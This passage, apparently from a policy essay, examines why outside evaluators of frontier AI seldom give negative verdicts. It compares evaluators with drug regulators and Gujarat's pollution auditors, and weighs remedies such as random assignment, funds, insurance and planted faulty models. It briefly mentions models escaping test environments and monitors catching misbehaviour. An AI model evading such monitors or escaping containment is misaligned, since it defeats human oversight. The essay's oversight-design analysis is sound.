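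The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing it is voluntary, and is one way for labs to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A lab that signs must bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that might pose systemic risks, meaning society-wide risks. It can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. It must also decide whether the risks are acceptable before it puts the model on the market, and send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

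Under the code, too, the lab both writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk, and an unfavourable outside evaluation does not block a release. Unlike in California, however, a regulator can intervene, because the AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission would have to act to stop a model, whereas the FDA can keep a drug off the market by withholding approval.

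OpenAI covers both sets of rules in a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models it has released and in some cases to risks from models it uses internally. The company considers the present rules insufficient. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks and called for mandatory national requirements, including common standards for testing and independent assessment.

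### OpenAI's safety cases

Later the same month, OpenAI accepted a burden of proof of its own by proposing that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, or structured argument about risk. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities can emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

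*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The team responsible for a run argues that its methods will keep the model aligned, that the model can't escape its test environment, and that monitors will catch it if it misbehaves. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

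Refusal is much more likely when any one reviewer can veto a run than when all reviewers must object. If three independent reviewers each have an 80% chance of objecting to an unsafe run, all three will object about half the time, but at least one will object about 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). Individual vetoes also produce more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of safe runs, together they will stop about 14% of them.

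But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, so they are unlikely to be independent of one another or indifferent to what the company would lose by stopping. OpenAI tries to counter this by holding senior leaders accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. It also gives auditors and its internal oversight bodies enough access to check that case, though the auditors have no veto. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company also required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

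This is closer to drug regulation than most of what labs do, because work is supposed to stop unless someone makes a good case for continuing. But OpenAI sets the standard, writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. A drug company with the same arrangement would approve its own drugs, though its chief scientist could object first.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Models change much faster than drugs. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months, half the time the FDA allows for a standard review of a new drug. The median delay after a failed first drug application is 435 days, and a delay that long would leave most models obsolete before they went on sale. Labs also keep adjusting a model's safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so a regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new review.

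A drug also has a stated purpose, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, so the FDA can use a trial to judge whether it works. People use the same AI model to write letters, debug software and look for security flaws, and attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders want to repair. The dispute over Fable 5 was about this overlap. Anthropic and its partners began drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks only after the order, which shows how far the field is from agreeing on anything like a primary endpoint, the main outcome a drug trial measures.

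A drug trial also cannot rule out rare disasters. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the company can be about 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A lab can run a model millions of times in testing, but an AI catastrophe might depend on how millions of people, some of them hostile, collectively use the model over months, and nobody can repeat those conditions 3,000 times before release.

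Delay has drawbacks as well. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The argument resembles Peltzman's but adds a risk with no close parallel in medicine. A drug does no harm while regulators keep it off the market, but if they hold back a dangerous model, a less careful foreign lab might release an equally dangerous one. Delay can also hurt security directly, since defenders lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

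These objections count more against copying the FDA's methods than against asking labs to prove something before release. The harder problem is deciding what labs would have to prove. UK AISI thinks the science is too young to certify any model as safe, and Anthropic warned that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The FDA avoids this problem because it doesn't require drugs to be harmless. It approves cancer drugs that make patients very ill if the company has shown that the benefit justifies the harm for a particular disease and dose.

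## Arrangements that would make negative verdicts easier to give

Congress would have to pass a law to give anyone the kind of power over AI models that the FDA has over drugs. Smaller changes, such as letting someone other than the lab choose the evaluator, might also make evaluators more willing to give negative verdicts. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

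### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the Board disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

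Many factories were paying for little more than an auditor's signature. They reported spending about 24,000 rupees on an average audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the Board at 473 plants, starting in 2009. About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

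- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the colleges' readings, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

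Towards the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

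The new system made false reports of this kind about 80% less likely. The share of particle readings just below the limit fell to 39%, still far more than the 14% the colleges found, so some false reporting continued.

*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports that the plants also cut their emissions by 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The Board usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit, so an honest report was less of a threat to plants closer to it.

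Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The reform therefore did not work just by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### What the experiment can tell us about AI

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably not have worked alone. An auditor who faced no repeat checks could have kept the higher fee and still invented the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still have attracted customers without random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped.

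AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in several ways. A pollution auditor compares a number with a legal limit, and someone else can repeat the reading ten days later. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and a regulator that had cut off utilities to about 10% of these plants in the year before the trial. Its auditors were making up data, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. The experiment is strong evidence that the way assessors get their work can distort what they report, and that changing it can undo much of the distortion, but it doesn't show how many more negative verdicts AI evaluators would give after a similar change.

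Gujarat has since adopted part of the package, requiring random assignment and double-checking from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. India's 2025 national audit rules also require random assignment, according to the tax and legal website TaxTMI. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire registered auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

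### Independent assignment

Suppose three AI evaluators would flag an unsafe model 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. A lab that knows this and wants to avoid a negative verdict will choose the third. If an independent body picks one at random instead, the chance of a negative verdict doubles to 60%, and evaluators no longer win work by being lenient.

The United States came close to trying this for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a plan, proposed by Senator Al Franken, in which a board would choose the agency that first rated each structured security. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea before acting. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but never put the plan into effect, so we don't know whether it would have made ratings more accurate.

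*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed arrangement for AI. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect fees from the companies, then choose and pay the evaluator for each assessment. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick a replacement.

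This would be hard with so few qualified evaluators. If only two organisations can properly test whether a model helps with virology, a random draw between them changes little, and there may be nobody left to check the result. Kalkar and colleagues propose rotating work among the evaluators qualified for each task and using some of the fund to train new ones.

Whoever controls the assigning body also gains influence over verdicts. A government that wanted its national champion to launch quickly could steer the work to a lenient evaluator, and one that disliked a lab could choose a strict one. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a committee whose members have fixed terms and must disclose their conflicts of interest should oversee assignments. That would help, but the same government might appoint the committee.

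Assigning an evaluator also does little if the lab can refuse it access. The evaluator would need access like METR's at Anthropic, but guaranteed by someone other than the lab. In the proposal, an arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and the evaluator could report "insufficient evidence." A lab could then not get a better verdict by withholding information.

American policy currently lets the labs choose their own auditors. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising to work with an "independent external auditor". Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The labs have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire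 auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This will probably produce more outside scrutiny, but the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those hired by Gujarat's factories.

### A common fund

Labs could also pay into a shared fund without giving anyone the power to assign evaluators to them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the fund also select the assessors. It suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimates this contribution at $10 million to $50 million.

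Cost is a weak objection to a fund of this size. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its partnership with Accenture, four times the top of that range.

Whether the labs can stop paying matters more. Koivula and Tlaie hope that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, will set up the fund. Kalkar and colleagues point to a similar arrangement at Meta, which put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta for more. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes contributions compulsory, as American law does for the body that oversees company auditors.

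The FDA shows that an assessor funded largely by industry fees can still refuse approval often, if companies must pay and cannot go elsewhere. But a fund only addresses financial dependence, so it would change a good deal for Apollo but very little for METR, which depends on the labs for access, not fees.

### A right to publish

An evaluator with a right to publish can announce its verdict even if the lab objects. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, claims much of this right. It lets a lab read its report in advance and identify confidential business information, which SecureBio may remove, but the lab may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also discloses whether redactions affected its conclusions, and publishes its own report or statement alongside the lab's where it considers disclosure appropriate.

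If evaluators had a right to publish, labs could no longer veto their finished reports. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report* showed that an evaluator may still hold things back to protect its relationship with the labs.

Labs may also respond by sharing less. A company choosing between an evaluator that will publish its verdict and one that lets the company veto publication may pick the one that accepts the veto, or show the other only what is already public. A rule barring all evaluators from accepting vetoes would prevent the first response, and requiring labs to give evaluators access would prevent the second.

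Kalkar and colleagues try to reconcile publication with secrecy by giving different readers different versions of the report. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a short statement of the overall result, the limits of the evaluation and exactly what the evaluator tested. The evaluator would also file its plan before testing, so the oversight body would know if a report went missing. Publishing a list of those plans would let everyone else know too, though a lab might object that the list revealed unannounced products.

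### Conflict-of-interest rules

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, relies mainly on disclosure. SecureBio, which helped write it, accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the evaluation's result. It states in its public reports whether it was paid.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes stricter rules under which auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a lab could not choose the auditor with the least demanding terms. People moving between labs and auditors would have to wait through a cooling-off period. Under such a rule, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could not have gone straight from assessing the company to working for it.

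Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess, a rule that American law already applies in part to financial auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too familiar with one lab.

Gujarat's old audit system is a warning against relying only on auditor rotation and penalties for false reports. It had both, but auditors still had to please one factory or another to get work.

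Cooling-off periods would also shrink a very small pool of experts. Someone who has just left a lab's safety team may know better than any outsider where the lab's tests are weak. If a job offer alone were enough to disqualify an evaluator, a lab could make offers to the evaluators it feared most. A better rule would bar people from judging their recent employer but let them evaluate other labs, though they might still be biased against their former employer's competitors.

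Even the organisations proposing reform have some of these ties. AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote auditing, has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

### Licensed private verifiers

Several American politicians favour licensing private organisations to check AI systems. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the nonprofit Fathom, promotes a version in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed organisations compete to verify that companies achieve them. Fathom argues that government alone cannot keep up with the technology.

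A 2026 Connecticut law allows a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval a company could use as evidence in a lawsuit. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require a licensed verifier to assess the largest developers every six months.

Such a law could make negative verdicts more common. A verifier would have to state whether a company met the standard, rather than only publish measurements and leave the conclusion to others. If the government wrote the standard, a lab could also no longer revise it while an evaluator was applying it.

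But the companies would usually still choose and pay their verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw. Licensing could even make opinion shopping worse. At present, a lab that expects a negative verdict can choose not to seek one. If it needed a certificate to comply with the law or defend itself in court, it would have the same reason to look for a lenient verifier as banks had to look for a rating agency that would give them a AAA rating.

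The Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER AI Act, would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make it safer to fail a model, because a lab could not easily sue over a false alarm. It would also make it safer to pass one, and company auditors probably issue warnings partly because they fear being sued over problems they miss.

Labs may also influence the standard itself. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could seldom prove before a release that a model posed such a risk, though a high bar may be sensible for government intervention.

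Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to supply "evidence, not verdicts", and would leave regulators and courts to decide what the findings mean for a release. A verifier could report that a system failed a specified requirement without having to recommend that a company cancel a launch. Such a report should be easier to write, but someone else would then have to draw the conclusion.

### Compulsory insurance

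AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the people who assess the risk would have their own money at stake. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion in insured damage, which gives the insurer an expected payout of $2 million a year. If an evaluator then finds a weakness that raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected payout rises to $20 million. An insurer that ignored the finding would undercharge by $18 million a year, so it has reason to hire strict evaluators and listen to them.

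Insurance also replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a price. An evaluator could report that a model was somewhat riskier than the last one, and the lab would pay a higher premium without having to cancel the release. Negative verdicts could become routine, as low ratings are for bonds. If no insurer would cover a model, a lab required to carry insurance could not legally release it, which is close to a binding refusal.

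Insurers have helped prevent accidents before. Koivula and Tlaie describe a steam boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners then formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection companies. But boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn which ones were dangerous.

Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Suppose ten labs operate for ten years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur. If the annual risk is 1 in 100, the chance is still 37%. An insurer would therefore learn little about the right price from a decade without a disaster. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies, and argues for a national incident database to supply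 the missing data.

An insurer also has no financial reason to care about damage beyond what it has to pay. If a policy covers $2 billion, a $200 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $2 billion one. CSIS recommends a federal backstop for losses too large for the private market, but if the government pays for the worst disasters, insurers will have less reason to look for the risks that could cause them.

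Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based mainly on how much computing power it uses. The scheme needs no insurance market, but if the fee depends only on computing power, an evaluator's negative verdict will not change it.

It is also unclear how strict insurers would be. In a post from the Institute for Law and AI, an employee of the AI Underwriting Company asks whether insurers would reduce harm or verification would become box-ticking. The company sells insurance services to the industry and helped fund AVERI, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome of these proposals.

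### Verdict rules written before testing

Before testing a model, an evaluator could write down which results would lead it to recommend against release, much as a drug company names its primary endpoint before a trial. It could do this without waiting for a law.

An evaluator might have a model attempt a dangerous task 50 times and give a negative verdict if it succeeds at least twice. Suppose a success rate of 1% is acceptable and one of 10% is not. A model with the lower rate would get a negative verdict about 9% of the time, and one with the higher rate about 97% of the time. The evaluator could publish both figures in advance. If it later raised a false alarm, it could show that it had followed a reasonable rule with a known error rate.

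Such a rule would also limit unconscious bias, because the evaluator would commit itself before it knew which result would please the lab. If the model failed, the evaluator could not stay silent without visibly breaking its own rule. But a lab that insisted on approving the rule could weaken it, so the evaluator should write it alone or agree on it with an outside body.

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly because fixed tests could miss new dangers. Evaluators can avoid some of this problem by writing a new rule for each model and departing from it only if they explain why. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their plans before testing, justify later changes, and report planned tests separately from later exploration. Nobody has tried to measure whether such plans would make AI evaluators give more negative verdicts.

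### Planted failures and repeat checks

Colleges in Gujarat could check pollution auditors because someone other than the auditor could measure the true level of pollution. A model with a planted fault could make similar checks possible for AI evaluators.

Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by the economist Rahman (2012), who proposed that an employer sometimes secretly change a situation and see whether the person monitoring it reports the change. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI evaluators, modelled on tests of forensic laboratories, that would hide simulated cases among real ones.

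Planting unsafe models among those that evaluators test can measure how often they give negative verdicts, and might also make them do so more often. Suppose an evaluator loses 9 units from a false alarm and 1 from a miss, so it gives a negative verdict only when it is more than 90% sure that a model is unsafe. If one in ten of the unsafe models it sees is planted, and missing a planted one loses it work worth 50 units, the average loss from a miss rises to 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 units. The evaluator then needs to be only about 60% sure to give a negative verdict.

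Comparing evaluators would not take many such tests. If ten models had serious faults, an evaluator that flags 80% of such models would catch at least six about 97% of the time. One that flags 30% would do so only about 5% of the time.

Ten full evaluations would still be expensive, and labs would have to supply convincing models and keep the secret. The organisers would have to reveal the secret to the evaluator before it published an alarming verdict on a model that nobody planned to sell. An evaluator that didn't report the fault might have been incompetent rather than timid, so the organisers would need to compare its private notes with its report.

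Asking a second evaluator to repeat one assessment in five would be cheaper and would not require deception. It would reveal when an evaluator was much more lenient than its peers, but not when they had all missed a fault or were all afraid to report it.

### Causes and remedies

The table matches each possible cause of the missing negative verdicts with the arrangements most likely to help.

| Cause | Most promising remedy | Main difficulty |
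|---|---|---|
| The lab pays the evaluator | Independent assignment, with fixed pay from a compulsory fund | An assigning body that industry or politicians could capture |
| The lab can withdraw access | Access guaranteed by law, with an arbitrator for disputes | Secrecy, and too few evaluators |
| Evaluators have ties to labs or hope to work there | Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off periods | Excludes some of the few experts |
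| The lab controls publication | A right to publish the verdict, and a list of evaluations begun | Labs may share less unless the law requires it |
| A false alarm costs the evaluator more than a miss | Verdict rules written before testing; planted failures; compulsory insurance | Rules can miss new dangers, planted tests are expensive, and insurers lack data |
| Thresholds are vague and tests are weak | Standards that labs cannot revise, and "insufficient evidence" as a possible verdict | The science is immature, and labs may influence the standards |
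| Nobody outside the lab can refuse a release | A legal power to refuse; compulsory insurance comes closest among the proposals here | Needs legislation, and mistakes would delay useful models |
| The models have been safe enough | None needed, though planted failures would help to test this explanation | Organisers need faults that are realistic and hard to recognise as tests |
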